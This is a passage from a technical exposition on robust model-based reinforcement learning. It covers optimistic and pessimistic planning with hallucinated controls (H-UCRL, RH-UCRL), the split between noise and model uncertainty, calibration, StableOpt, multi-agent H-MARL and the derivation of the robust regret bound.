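For Gaussian processes, Curi and colleagues can prove that it holds. They assume that f is smooth in the sense that the kernel defines, with a complexity of at most B. A sufficient factor then has the form

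β = B + c·√(2·ln(1/δ) + 2γ)

where c grows with the noise level and γ measures how much the data can reveal about f. (The quantity γ also limits the complexity measure Γ in the regret bound.) Extra confidence is cheap, since going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.001 only raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 6.9. But the user has to know B in advance, and measurements on a real car don't supply it.

The condition covers only predictions one step ahead. Curi and colleagues count this as an advantage over Thompson sampling, which draws one model at random and plans as if it were true. In an ensemble, one network may be optimistic about the first half of a manoeuvre and pessimistic about the second, and another the reverse. Thompson sampling uses one of them for the whole episode, whereas a hallucinated control can take a favourable value at every step. Curi and colleagues suspect that this explains why Thompson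 sampling did worse in their 2020 experiments.

### What happens if the model confuses them

Suppose a model has seen so much data that its networks agree, and only the noise variance of 0.04 remains. A planner that treats this noise as ignorance will still allow for f being up to 2·0.2 = 0.4 away from the mean, however long it trains. If the errors add up over a fifty-step episode, real noise typically moves the final state by about 0.2·√50 ≈ 1.4, but the planner allows for 0.4 in the same direction at every step, or 20 in total.

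An optimistic agent that mistakes noise for ignorance never stops exploring, because it keeps returning to noisy places where it assumes a good outcome. An and colleagues describe the same problem in curious robots as the "noisy TV", because a robot that seeks out whatever it can't predict may stay in front of a flickering screen forever. The mistake also overstates the adversary's power, because the pessimistic estimate assumes bad luck at every step. The adversary may then steer the car toward bumpy stretches instead of probing the car's real weaknesses.

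This mistake is easy to make in code. The appendix to the 2020 paper by Curi and colleagues describes fitting one Gaussian to the whole ensemble and using its variance for the error bars. If implemented literally, the error bars would include the noise, and the range in the example would widen from ±0.28 to ±0.49.

The opposite mistake is to count ignorance as noise, which makes the planner average over all the uncertainty in the learned model. This is why the pendulum described earlier never left the bottom. Curi and colleagues show that averaging is the same as setting β to 0 when there is only one step and the reward equals the next state. The agent then picks the action with the highest predicted mean, like the agent that stayed with option A in the two-option example.

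Averaging also hides how errors build up, because an error in f can repeat at every step while noise varies. If f is 1.3 at every step in the example, the mean prediction is off by 0.2 each time, which adds up to 10 after fifty steps. Picking one of the five networks at random at each step models their disagreement as independent noise, which would contribute only about 1 (0.14·√50) over the same fifty steps.

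### Why calibration is hard to ensure

Curi and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not calibrated in general. Networks with the same architecture and overlapping data can agree and all be wrong. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement as a good indicator of model error only if the networks are flexible enough to represent the real dynamics. When models predict in their own compressed state space, as many camera-based ones do, their networks agree only about the compressed states. *Biased Dreams* (2026) examines the limits of treating that agreement as evidence about the real environment.

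The usual remedy is *recalibration*, which rescales the error bars until they match held-out data. In their 2021 experiments, Curi and colleagues set aside 10% of the agent's transitions after each episode. They then searched between 0.01 and 100 for the scaling factor that made the predicted intervals cover the right share of the observed next states. They kept β at 1 throughout. With that value, the range in the example would shrink to ±0.14.

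The held-out transitions come from the same episodes as the training data, so they contain nothing about situations the agent hasn't met. If it has never braked on ice, recalibration can't correct the error bars for ice. An adversary that looks for weaknesses will tend to find such situations. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the related point that calibration on average doesn't guarantee calibration in rare, safety-critical cases. For example, if 2% of the transitions are on ice and the intervals cover none of those but 97% of the rest, overall coverage is still about 95%.

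Recalibration can't check the split either. The observed next states contain both noise and model error, so they only test the total variance. In the example, a noise variance of 0.02 and an epistemic variance of 0.04 would give the same total of 0.06 and pass the same test, but the plausible range would be ±0.40 instead of ±0.28.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested the error bars of a learned dynamics model for robots. The model was better at ranking its predictions by reliability than at estimating how large the errors would be. A larger β can fix error bars that are too narrow by the same factor everywhere, but not ones that are off by different factors in different places. On four held-out runs of 400 steps, however, the ranking by epistemic uncertainty looked no better than chance one step ahead, with the right tendency in 23 of 45 state dimensions. The paper attributes that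 result to having too few runs to test the ranking, not to the model.

### Does the split depend on the model?

What counts as noise depends on what the model includes. In the first section's example, hot brakes grip less. If the state leaves out the brakes' temperature, the same pedal pressure gives varying results, and the model treats the variation as noise. If a thermometer adds the temperature to the state, the model can learn how it affects braking. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can explain part of what a simpler one treats as irreducible.

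Some critics conclude that the two categories are too crude. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for more than two concepts. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), summarizing the debate, reports that defenders think the split makes sense relative to a stated setup. Curi and colleagues state such a setup, in which the dynamics are f(s, a, ā) plus independent noise, so the split is well defined within their model. But this assumption may be false in practice. For example, brake temperature changes slowly, so if it is missing from the state, its effect, which the model treats as noise, pushes the same way for many steps in a row and doesn't average out within an episode.

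*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case that fits neither category. The unknown quantity isn't random, and no amount of data from normal operation reveals it, but a single observation of a different kind does. Similarly, driving a car another million kilometres on dry summer roads won't show how its tyres grip on ice, but one winter test would. Whether ignorance shrinks therefore depends on which experiments the learner can carry out. In Curi and colleagues' scheme, the learner also controls the adversary during training, so it can create conditions that normal operation wouldn't produce.

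### Tests of the separation

An and colleagues tested several methods on data from a simulated robot that moves around a room and measures the temperature. The temperature is random in one region, and the robot can't enter a hidden room. Estimates of noise should be highest in the random region, and estimates of ignorance should be highest in the hidden room. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a point inside the relevant region above one outside it, so guessing scores 0.5.

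| Method | Noise: random region | Ignorance: hidden room |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Ensemble | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Dropout (switches off random parts of one network) | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Deep evidential regression | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Compressed data representation | 0.89 | 0.998 |

A standard Gaussian process assumes the same noise level everywhere, so it can't identify a noisy region. The ensemble's scores are more worrying because ensembles are the usual choice in this field. An and colleagues' own method did best. It trains a network to distinguish recorded transitions from invented ones, then searches for next states that the network classifies as real. Its ignorance score also includes a direct measure of how much data lies nearby, which helps a lot when the test is to find a room with no data. The experiment shows that separation can fail, but it covers only one small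 two-dimensional problem and doesn't measure how often separation fails on robots.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran larger tests on image classification, comparing 19 methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. Twelve of the methods estimate both noise and ignorance. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every one of the twelve. The researchers concluded that no method separates noise from ignorance. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

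de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is the wrong test, since good estimates should be correlated if the true uncertainties are. They changed one source at a time instead, by retraining on between 1% and 100% of the data or by shuffling a growing share of the labels. With an ImageNet ensemble trained from scratch, the ignorance estimate hardly responded to label noise, with a correlation of 0.015. The noise estimate, however, followed the size of the dataset with a correlation of 0.947. For a plausible set this is the better way round, because its width depends only on the ignorance estimate.

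The two results are less contradictory than they look. Mucsányi and colleagues started from pretrained networks, and de Jong and colleagues found that an ensemble built from one pretrained network confuses the two uncertainties almost completely, because its members start from the same weights and hardly disagree. Dynamics models usually train from scratch, which should help keep the two apart. But the 0.015 comes from a formula for class probabilities. When de Jong and colleagues applied the variance split used in dynamics models to classifiers, the ignorance estimate followed label noise with a correlation above 0.725. Converting the outputs into probabilities may cause part of that correlation, so the 0.725 doesn't carry over directly to robots.

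In reinforcement learning itself, most of the evidence is indirect. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that simulated trajectories become too random when a planner picks a different network at each step. Their method, Infoprop, estimates the noise that the networks have in common and removes their disagreement. In the five-network example, it would keep the variance of 0.04 and remove the 0.02 due to disagreement. It also adds up the information lost to model error and stops a simulated trajectory when the loss gets too large.

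On a simulated one-legged hopper, Infoprop produced trajectories of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the real data. Two earlier methods stopped after 10 or 11 steps, though their settings imposed those limits. Infoprop assumes that, wherever it uses the model, the networks don't underestimate the noise and share no error. Learning was unstable on a simulated humanoid, and Frauenknecht and colleagues blame this instability mainly on the part of the algorithm that estimates future rewards.

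In a hardware test reported by Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), a small unicycle robot used Infoprop to learn to race. After 11 minutes of real driving, it clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a model. Infoprop separated noise from ignorance well enough for that task, but it relies less on this separation than a robust optimistic method does. Infoprop avoids places where the networks disagree, so its error bars only have to show where the model is unreliable. The method of Curi and colleagues sends the agent and the adversary into those places, and its guarantee depends on the size of the error bars there.

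## Choosing both players' policies from one learned model

For every state and pair of actions, a calibrated model gives a mean prediction μ with an error bar of ±β·σ. The learner must find good policies for the agent and the adversary without knowing which of the dynamics consistent with these error bars is the true one. The two-player method extends a single-agent one.

### Hallucinated control

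An optimistic planner has to search through all the functions that fit within the error bars. Curi and colleagues made this search practical in their 2020 paper by writing every such function as

f̃(s, a) = μ(s, a) + β·σ(s, a)·η(s, a)

where η gives a number between −1 and 1 for each state variable. At η = 1 the next state is at the top of its error bar, at 0 it equals the mean prediction, and at −1 it is at the bottom. In the five-network example, the mean was 1.1 and the error bar 0.28, so η = 0.5 stands for a next value of 1.24. Choosing a plausible model is therefore the same as choosing η.

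Under a given policy, the action depends only on the state, so η also becomes a rule that gives numbers for every state. A policy is exactly such a rule. The planner can therefore treat η as a second set of controls, the hallucinated controls, which act on the output of the dynamics while the brake pedal acts on the input. The resulting algorithm is H-UCRL, short for Hallucinated Upper-Confidence Reinforcement Learning. In each episode it picks

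πₜ = argmax over π of [ max over η of J(μ + βση, π) ]

Suppose the car's model predicts that full braking reduces the speed by 2 km/h in each step, give or take 0.5. From 50 km/h, the mean prediction implies a stopping distance of about 17 metres. The distance is 14 metres if η takes its most favourable value throughout, and 23 if it takes its least favourable. If the reward favours arriving quickly, the optimistic planner starts braking 14 metres before the line. The real car can't control η, so if the mean prediction was right, it stops more than three metres past the line. The data from this hard stop then narrow the error bars for the next plan.

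The reward doesn't penalise the planner for using η, even when it penalises motor effort. This lets H-UCRL solve the pendulum task, in which an average-case planner left the pendulum hanging at the bottom. In its first episode, H-UCRL found an imagined trajectory that swung the pendulum upright. The real pendulum didn't follow it at first, but the real and imagined trajectories came to match as the model improved.

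This approach makes the planning problem larger. Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, has 6 motor inputs and 17 state variables, so the planner has to choose 23 numbers at each step instead of 6. Curi and colleagues also prove that the search can leave out functions η that jump abruptly, which justifies using a neural network for η.

H-UCRL only needs error bars that are correct one step ahead, which gives it an advantage over Thompson sampling. Curi and colleagues estimate that if B networks are varied enough for one step, Thompson sampling would need B^H networks for H steps. With B = 5 and H = 50, that is about 10^35 networks.

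Because η can take a new value at every step, H-UCRL can be too optimistic. For example, η may make the modelled brakes strong at 30 km/h and weak at 29 km/h if that improves the plan's predicted outcome, although no real car behaves like this. The agent may then try manoeuvres that a more coherent model would have ruled out.

To solve the enlarged problem, Curi and colleagues combine two standard planners. Between episodes, a policy search trains neural networks for π and η inside the model. During an episode, a second planner starts from the networks' outputs, simulates many short sequences of real and hallucinated actions from the current state, and keeps the best sequence. The system executes only the real action. The second planner corrects some of the first one's errors because it receives the true state at every step, but it is too slow to run in real time.

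### Two estimates and two choices

With an adversary, μ, σ and η also depend on the adversary's action ā. In their 2021 paper, Curi and colleagues compute two returns for a pair of policies:

Jᵒ(π, π̄) = max over η of J(μ + βση, π, π̄)

Jᵖ(π, π̄) = min over η of J(μ + βση, π, π̄)

These are the *optimistic* and *pessimistic estimates*. If the model is calibrated, the true return of the pair lies between them. Both policies are given, so the gap comes only from uncertainty about the dynamics. For example, if the adversary's policy is to make the road icy below 20 km/h, both estimates are computed with ice below that speed and differ only in how well the tyres grip it.

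The algorithm is called RH-UCRL, where R stands for "robust". Each episode has four steps:

1. The learner picks the agent's policy, πₜ = argmax over π of [ min over π̄ of Jᵒ(π, π̄) ].
2. It picks the adversary's policy, π̄ₜ = argmin over π̄ of Jᵖ(πₜ, π̄).
3. It runs both policies together for one episode on the real system.
4. It adds the observed transitions to its data, refits the model and resets the system.

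The algorithm first chooses the agent's policy. It evaluates each candidate against the adversary that is worst for it, assuming the dynamics most favorable to the agent among those consistent with the data. It then fixes the agent's policy and chooses the adversary's policy that gives the agent the worst result, this time assuming the least favorable dynamics consistent with the data.

Ganguly and colleagues, whose algorithm RHC-UCRL adds a safety constraint to this scheme, describe it as maintaining "optimism over both agent and adversary policies". The adversary gains whatever the agent loses, so its return is −J, and the highest plausible value of −J is −Jᵖ. An estimate that is pessimistic for the agent is therefore optimistic for the adversary. The second step is H-UCRL with the adversary as the learner, the agent's policy as part of the environment and the sign of the reward reversed.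 If the adversary has only one policy to choose from, the first step is ordinary H-UCRL.

The two steps involve different adversaries. The first step considers a worst-case adversary under dynamics that favour the agent, but only the adversary chosen in the second step acts on the real system.

### An example with intervals

Suppose the agent has two policies, A and B, and the adversary has two moves, x and y. The learner doesn't know the true value of any combination, but the model gives an interval from Jᵖ to Jᵒ for each.

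| | Interval against x | Interval against y | True value against x | True value against y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | [4, 7] | [3, 9] | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Policy B | [5, 6] | [4.5, 5.5] | 5.5 | 5 |

The robust value of A is 3.5 and that of B is 5, so B is the better policy. RH-UCRL starts with A because A's smaller upper end is 7 and B's is only 5.5. The adversary then compares the lower ends of A's intervals, 4 and 3, and plays y, which has the lower one. The episode returns about 3.5. If that is enough to shrink the interval for A against y to a point, A's optimistic robust value falls from 7 to 3.5, and the agent switches to B. The adversary plays y again, and the return is about 5. This is still above 3.5, so the agent stays with B, and its only regret is the 1.5 from playing A in the first episode.

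Suppose the adversary uses the midpoints of the intervals instead. For A, the midpoints are 5.5 against x and 6 against y, so the adversary plays x, and the episode returns about 5.8. The midpoint for y is still 6, so the adversary keeps playing x. Policy A's optimistic robust value is now 5.8, above B's 5.5, so the agent keeps A and y is never tested. The agent loses 1.5 of robust value in every episode, or 150 over a hundred episodes, while its observed returns look better than B could have achieved. Curi and colleagues test a version with this kind of adversary, called BestResponse, in their experiments.

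Reusing the adversary from the agent's own planning problem fails in the same way. That adversary compares the upper ends of A's intervals, 7 and 9, and also plays x. The first episode lowers the 7 to 5.8, which makes x look even better to the adversary. RH-UCRL therefore needs its second step, even though the first has already computed an adversary.

An agent that also chose its policy by the lower ends would do well here, because it would compare 3 for A with 4.5 for B and pick B at once. But suppose the true value of A against y were 8 instead of 3.5. The robust value of A would then be 5.8, and this agent would still choose B forever, losing 0.8 per episode. RH-UCRL would try A against y, then against x, and keep choosing A.

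The example simplifies how the learner gets its intervals. A real episode returns one noisy trajectory, which rarely determines the value of a pair of policies. But the learner uses that trajectory to improve a model of the dynamics that all the pairs share. If x and y are two levels of friction, the learner also learns something about y from data collected under x, so the midpoint adversary may not stay stuck. The failure is most likely when the harmful move leads to states that the other moves don't reach.

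### Which policy to keep

An optimistic agent may still be exploring in its last episode, so its last policy isn't always a good one to deploy. After T episodes, RH-UCRL returns the policy πₜ from the episode with the highest pessimistic estimate Jᵖ(πₜ, π̄ₜ). This requires no extra computation because the second step has already computed that estimate. If the model is calibrated, the estimate is also a lower bound on the robust value of πₜ, because π̄ₜ is the adversary that minimises it.

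In the example, A gets 3 in the first episode and B gets 4.5 in the second. A learner that stops after two episodes outputs B with a guaranteed return of 4.5, although the true robust value is 5. The guarantee is low because the learner computed it before seeing B played.

### StableOpt, the version with one step

The rule of choosing one side by its upper bounds and the other by its lower bounds comes from a problem without states or time. Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, look for an input x at which an unknown function has a high value even after an adversary shifts x by a small amount δ. A broad hill is then better than a taller but narrow spike. Their algorithm, StableOpt, uses the upper and lower error bars of a Gaussian process:

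x = argmax over x of [ min over δ of upper(x + δ) ]

δ = argmin over δ of lower(x + δ)

StableOpt then measures the function at x + δ and updates the error bars. Its choices of x and δ become the first two steps of RH-UCRL if policies replace x and δ and the two return estimates replace the error bars. Curi and colleagues name StableOpt as their inspiration, and Ilija Bogunovic co-wrote both papers.

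In one test, the function has a peak of 20.82, but a shift of at most 0.5 from that point can lower the value to −22.34. The most robust point guarantees a value of at least −4.33 under any such shift. With 100 measurements per run, StableOpt clearly did better than the other methods, which ended up reporting points near the peak.

Another test supports the argument against reusing the agent's own adversary. The task was to find which of 80 groups of films had the highest minimum rating from a given user. After choosing a group, StableOpt asked the user to rate the film with the lowest lower bound. A rival method chose groups the same way but asked about the film with the lowest upper bound. StableOpt was the only method to find the best group.

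Bogunovic and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of measurements StableOpt needs. For very smooth functions, this number grows as one over the square of the permitted error, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many measurements. They show that no algorithm can do much better. Their hardest cases are functions with narrow valleys that a learner can easily miss and the adversary can push the chosen point into.

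Like RH-UCRL, StableOpt returns the candidate with the best worst-case lower bound. The theorem uses the bound computed for each candidate in the round when the algorithm chose it. In the experiments, Bogunovic and colleagues recompute all the bounds with the latest data, which is easy for a function of a few variables. To do the same, RH-UCRL would have to solve a new planning problem for every old policy.

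### Neural networks and gradients

The learner can compare all the intervals when there are only two policies and two moves, but a robot has infinitely many possible policies, so Curi and colleagues use neural networks and improve them step by step. The agent's problem needs networks for π, π̄ and η, and the adversary's problem needs separate networks for π̄ and η, making five in all.

Each problem also needs a *critic*, a network that estimates the future return from a given state and set of actions. To train it with fitted Q-iteration, the learner repeatedly simulates a step in the model, adds the reward for that step to the critic's estimate for the next state, and adjusts the critic toward this sum. In the agent's problem, η shifts the simulated next state toward higher returns, which makes the critic optimistic, while in the adversary's problem it shifts the state toward lower returns,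 which makes the critic pessimistic.

The critic is a smooth function of the actions, so the learner can calculate how a small change in any network's weights would change the estimated return. In the agent's problem, it adjusts the weights of π and η to raise the estimated return (gradient ascent) and those of π̄ to lower it (gradient descent). In the adversary's problem, it keeps π fixed and adjusts the weights of both π̄ and η to lower the estimated return.

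In the main experiments, the learner simulated three steps ahead with the model and relied on the critics for the rest of the episode, so most of the long-range optimism and pessimism had to come from them. Curi and colleagues did not tune their software's default settings.

### What is lost when the planning is only approximate

The theory of RH-UCRL assumes that the planner can solve the max-min problem for given dynamics. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally hard even when the dynamics are known, and Ganguly and colleagues say the same of the two problems in their algorithm.

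Gradient ascent and descent can fail to find a solution even in a simple game. Suppose the return is u·v, where the agent controls u, the adversary controls v, and both can be positive or negative. Neither player can gain by moving away from u = v = 0. But if both follow their gradients at the same time, they circle around that point and slowly drift outward. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 64% in a hundred steps. Practical methods can dampen such cycles, but with neural networks there is no general guarantee that the two players converge to a solution.

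The interval example shows how such failures can affect RH-UCRL. Suppose the search for a helpful η gets stuck and finds an optimistic return of only 4.8 for A against x, although 7 is plausible and the true return is 5.8. The agent now starts with B. Even after B has earned about 5 against y, it still looks better than A, so the agent never tries A and has no way to detect that its supposed upper limit for A is too low. B happens to be the right choice here, but the agent would also choose it if A were better.

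The search for the adversary can also get stuck at x. If this happens in the agent's problem, the agent still estimates A's return as 7 after seeing it earn 3.5 against y, so it keeps playing A. If it happens in the adversary's problem, the learner only ever tests A against x, as with the midpoint adversary. After seeing A earn 5.8 against x, the learner records 5.8 as A's pessimistic estimate. The final selection then outputs A with a supposed guarantee of 5.8, although A's robust value is 3.5.

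If the planner's errors on the two problems add up to ε in an episode, the bound on that episode's loss rises by only ε, and the bound on the regret rises by the sum of these errors over all episodes. An error of 0.1 in every episode adds 100 over a thousand episodes, so this part of the bound grows linearly. If the error shrinks as 0.1/√t, the total is only about 6. The learner can try to reduce the error by planning for longer, which takes computing time but no new data. However, measuring ε requires knowing the exact solution.

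### When the other players are not hostile

Other drivers usually want to get home, not to cause a crash. Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause (2022), in *Efficient Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Optimistic Equilibrium Computation*, extend hallucinated control to any number of agents, each with its own reward. Their algorithm is called H-MARL, for Hallucinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning. The next state depends on all the agents' actions, and the agents share one learned model of it. For every combination of policies, agent i gets its own optimistic value:

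UCBⁱ(π) = max over η of agent i's expected return under μ + βση

π stands for the policies of all the agents. Each agent has its own η, so their predictions can contradict each other. For example, two cars might each predict that the same third car will make room for it, even if the third car can only do so for one of them. The estimates are still valid, because each only has to be an upper bound on one agent's true return.

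With these values, H-MARL has a game but no single worst case to plan for, so it looks for a *coarse correlated equilibrium* instead. This is a probability distribution over combinations of policies from which no agent can gain, on average, by opting out in advance and using some other fixed policy while the others follow the distribution. In symbols, for every agent i and every alternative policy π′,

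E[Vⁱ(π)] ≥ E[Vⁱ(π′, π⁻ⁱ)]

where Vⁱ is agent i's expected return, π⁻ⁱ stands for the other agents' policies, and E is the average over draws from the distribution.

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same time. A driver gets 1 for going alone, 0 for waiting and −10 if both go and crash. If a coin toss decides who goes, each gets 0.5 on average. A driver who ignores the coin and always goes, while the other follows it, gets 1 half the time and −10 the other half, which averages −4.5. A driver who always waits gets 0. Neither driver gains by ignoring the coin, so the coin toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is correlated because both drivers' choices depend on the same coin, and coarse because each driver decides whether to follow the coin before it lands. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents' choices are independent.

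In each round, H-MARL computes such an equilibrium for the optimistic values, draws one combination of policies from it, plays an episode and updates the model. At the end, it returns the equilibrium from the round in which the largest gap between any agent's optimistic and pessimistic values was smallest. It can't use RH-UCRL's rule of taking the highest lower bound, because the agents have different objectives.

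In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' optimistic values are Jᵒ and −Jᵖ, the same two estimates RH-UCRL uses. In the interval example, H-MARL would also play A against y and then B against y. The methods differ when the order of moves matters. In the lane game, RH-UCRL's agent commits to a lane first and gets 0. H-MARL lets both players randomise, so the agent gets 1/2 on average.

Sessa and colleagues prove that errors in computing the equilibrium add up in the regret, as they do for RH-UCRL. Instead of searching for the best η, they draw a few random values at each step and keep the one that leads to the highest immediate reward, which takes less computation. This underestimates the optimistic value. If only one state variable matters and higher is better, the best of five random draws averages 0.67 instead of 1. The method also works poorly when rewards are rare, because the immediate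 reward then doesn't indicate which η is useful. For such problems, they suggest simulating several complete trajectories and keeping the best one.

H-MARL was tested in a driving simulator with two self-driving cars and a third car that simulated a human driver, whose behavior the algorithm had to learn. While learning to merge, the self-driving cars reached their goals 81% of the time, compared with 72% when they planned using the model's mean prediction. H-MARL treated the human's reactions as part of the unknown dynamics, not as the choices of another player, so the self-driving cars planned for whichever plausible reaction suited them best. RH-UCRL could instead treat the human driver as the adversary, and the agent would then have to plan for a driver who closes the gap it is trying to merge into.

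## The regret bound and the assumptions behind it

RH-UCRL tries policies that look good on optimistic assumptions, so it will play some bad ones while it learns. Curi and colleagues prove a limit on the total damage. They measure it by the *robust regret* after T episodes:

R_T = Σ [ min over π̄ of J(f, π*, π̄) − min over π̄ of J(f, πₜ, π̄) ], summed over t = 1, …, T

Each term is the robust value of the best policy minus the robust value of the policy used in episode t. Each policy faces the adversary that is worst for it, which may not be the adversary π̄ₜ that played in that episode. So, as the earlier example with the midpoint adversary showed, robust regret isn't the reward lost during training.

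### The theorem

With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust regret of RH-UCRL is at most

4 · L_r · C^H · β_T^H · H^(3/2) · √(T · Γ_T), where C = (1 + L_f + 2L_σ) · √(1 + L_π² + L_π̄²)

The theorem gives only the order of growth, and the factor 4 comes from its proof. H is the horizon, and β_T is the number of standard deviations that the error bars extend in the last episode. The proof assumes that β is at least 1 and never decreases. A smaller δ makes β larger.

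Each L is a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a function can change. If L_f = 2, for example, two inputs that are 0.1 apart lead to next states at most 0.2 apart. L_r limits the reward in the same way, L_σ limits the width σ of the error bars, and L_π and L_π̄ limit the policies of the agent and the adversary.

Γ_T describes how hard the dynamics are to learn:

Γ_T = max over all possible data of Σ ‖σₜ₋₁(s, a, ā)‖², summed over all transitions in T episodes

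The subscript t − 1 means that the uncertainty at each transition is the model's uncertainty before that episode. If the model never learned anything, Γ_T and the regret bound would both grow linearly with T. Suppose instead that there is only one possible input, the agent tries it once per episode, and the Gaussian process from the previous sections has λ = 0.25. The squared uncertainties then add up to 2.8 after a thousand episodes and only 4.5 after a million.

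For Gaussian processes in general, Curi and colleagues limit Γ_T through the *information gain*, which measures how much a set of observations reduces the uncertainty about f. It equals ½ Σ ln(1 + σ²/λ), with one term per observation, so surprising places count for more than familiar ones. If γₙ is the largest information gain that n observations can give, and p is the number of state variables, then

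Γ_T ≤ 2e · p · H · γ_pHT

The factor e appears because the model learns only between episodes, so by the end of an episode its variances are out of date by up to pH observations. Each observation can shrink a variance by a factor of at most 1 + 1/λ. With λ = pH, pH observations shrink it by a factor of less than e, about 2.72. The proofs therefore set λ to pH rather than to the noise variance.

### From regret to the gap between two estimates

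The proof first bounds the regret of a single episode. This step uses four inequalities, each following from how RH-UCRL picks its policies or from the calibration of the model.

1. min J(f, π*, π̄) ≤ min Jᵒ(π*, π̄). The true dynamics are plausible, so the optimistic estimate is at least the true return against every adversary.
2. min Jᵒ(π*, π̄) ≤ min Jᵒ(πₜ, π̄). RH-UCRL chose πₜ because it maximises this quantity.
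3. min Jᵒ(πₜ, π̄) ≤ Jᵒ(πₜ, π̄ₜ). A minimum over all adversaries is no higher than the value for one of them.
4. min J(f, πₜ, π̄) ≥ min Jᵖ(πₜ, π̄) = Jᵖ(πₜ, π̄ₜ). The pessimistic estimates are lower bounds, and RH-UCRL chose π̄ₜ because it minimises them.

Together they give

regret in episode t ≤ Jᵒ(πₜ, π̄ₜ) − Jᵖ(πₜ, π̄ₜ)

The right-hand side involves only the pair that played, and the episode's data comes from that pair. If the regret is large, the gap must be large too, so the model's predictions for that pair must have been uncertain before the episode. In the interval example, A against y has the interval from 3 to 9, so the gap is 6, and the true regret is 1.5.

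The equality in line 4 fails for the midpoint adversary. It plays x against A, and the gap for that pair shrinks to zero while the regret stays at 1.5.

### How one-step errors compound

The gap comes from errors in predicting whole trajectories, while the model's error bars cover only one step. To connect the two, the proof compares the real trajectory with an imagined one. Both start in the same state, use the same two policies and receive the same noise, but the imagined one follows some plausible dynamics f̃. Let dₕ be the distance between the two states after h steps. The proof shows that

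dₕ₊₁ ≤ (L_f + 2βL_σ) · √(1 + L_π² + L_π̄²) · dₕ + 2β · ‖σ(real state)‖

The last term is the new error. Both f and f̃ lie within β·σ of the mean prediction, so they can differ by up to 2β·σ at the same input. The other term is the old error, which grows in three ways. The true dynamics can multiply any existing distance by up to L_f. Both players react to the state, so they also act differently on the two trajectories, which accounts for the square root. Finally, the model's uncertainty may be higher at the imagined state than at the real one, by up to L_σ·dₕ. The proof has to express this uncertainty in terms of real states because only they supply data.

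With L_f = L_π = L_π̄ = 1, L_σ = 0.5 and β = 2, the old error can grow by a factor of 3·√3, or about 5.2, at every step. An error of 0.01 after the first step could reach about 28,000 by the tenth. This is farther than a car can travel in a second, but the inequality doesn't include that physical limit.

A distance between states changes the reward by at most L_r times the distance between the inputs. Adding this up over the episode, for both the optimistic and the pessimistic trajectory, gives

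Jᵒ − Jᵖ ≤ 4 · L_r · β^H · C^H · Σ E[ Σ ‖σ‖ ]

The inner sum runs over the steps before step h, the outer sum runs over h, and E averages over the noise. To reach the compact factor C^H·β^H, the proof replaces the growth factor with the larger number C·β, which is 10.4 in the example. Because C is always greater than 1, this replacement also hides the case of a stable system, where the growth factor is below 1 and old errors fade.

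### Adding up the episodes

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. For 3 and 4, this gives 7 ≤ √2 · √25 ≈ 7.07. Applying the inequality to the regrets of the T episodes gives the factor √T and leaves a sum of squared uncertainties, which Γ_T bounds. The double sum above counts each step's uncertainty up to H times, which gives a factor of H, and applying the inequality again within each episode multiplies this by √H, for a total of H^(3/2).

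So the regret grows with √T because the total squared uncertainty is limited. The worst case is an even spread of Γ_T/T per episode. The regret per episode is then proportional to √(Γ_T/T), and T of these add up to √(T·Γ_T). (Strictly, Γ_T limits the uncertainty along the trajectories that the agent experienced, while the sum contains averages over the noise. A standard concentration inequality covers the difference at the cost of a constant factor and a logarithmic term.)

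### The policy that the learner keeps

Curi and colleagues prove in a corollary that the policy RH-UCRL returns, the one with the highest pessimistic estimate, has a robust value within ε of the best one if

T / (β_T^(2H) · Γ_T) ≥ 16 · L_r² · H³ · C^(2H) / ε²

Because of this choice, the policy's shortfall from the best robust value, measured with its pessimistic estimate, is the smallest of the T shortfalls. It therefore can't exceed their average, which the proof of the theorem bounds. To halve ε, the learner needs somewhat more than four times as many episodes, because β_T and Γ_T also grow.

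### Rates for two kernels

For a Gaussian process, β grows roughly as √γ, so β^H·√Γ_T grows roughly as γ to the power (H + 1)/2. With q and q̄ action variables for the two players, Curi and colleagues get these rates:

| Kernel | Order of the robust regret |
|---|---|
| Linear | H^(3/2) · p · [(p + q + q̄) · ln(pTH)]^((H+1)/2) · √T |
| Squared-exponential (very smooth functions) | H^(3/2) · p · [ln(pTH)]^((p+q+q̄)(H+1)/2) · √T |

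Both are sublinear, since any power of a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than √T. "Eventually" can take a while. The braking car has two state variables and one action variable per player. With H = 10, the logarithm in the squared-exponential rate has the exponent 22, and the bound on the average regret per episode rises until about 6 × 10^17 episodes before it starts to fall. For the linear kernel the exponent is 5.5 and the turn comes after about 3,000 episodes. (Sukhija and colleagues list an information gain for the squared-exponential kernel with one more power of the logarithm, which would delay the turn further.)

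Kernels for rougher functions often have an information gain γ that grows as a power of T. The bound is then sublinear only if γ grows more slowly than T^(1/(H+1)), or T^(1/11) in the example, so a sublinear γ isn't enough.

### The bound in numbers

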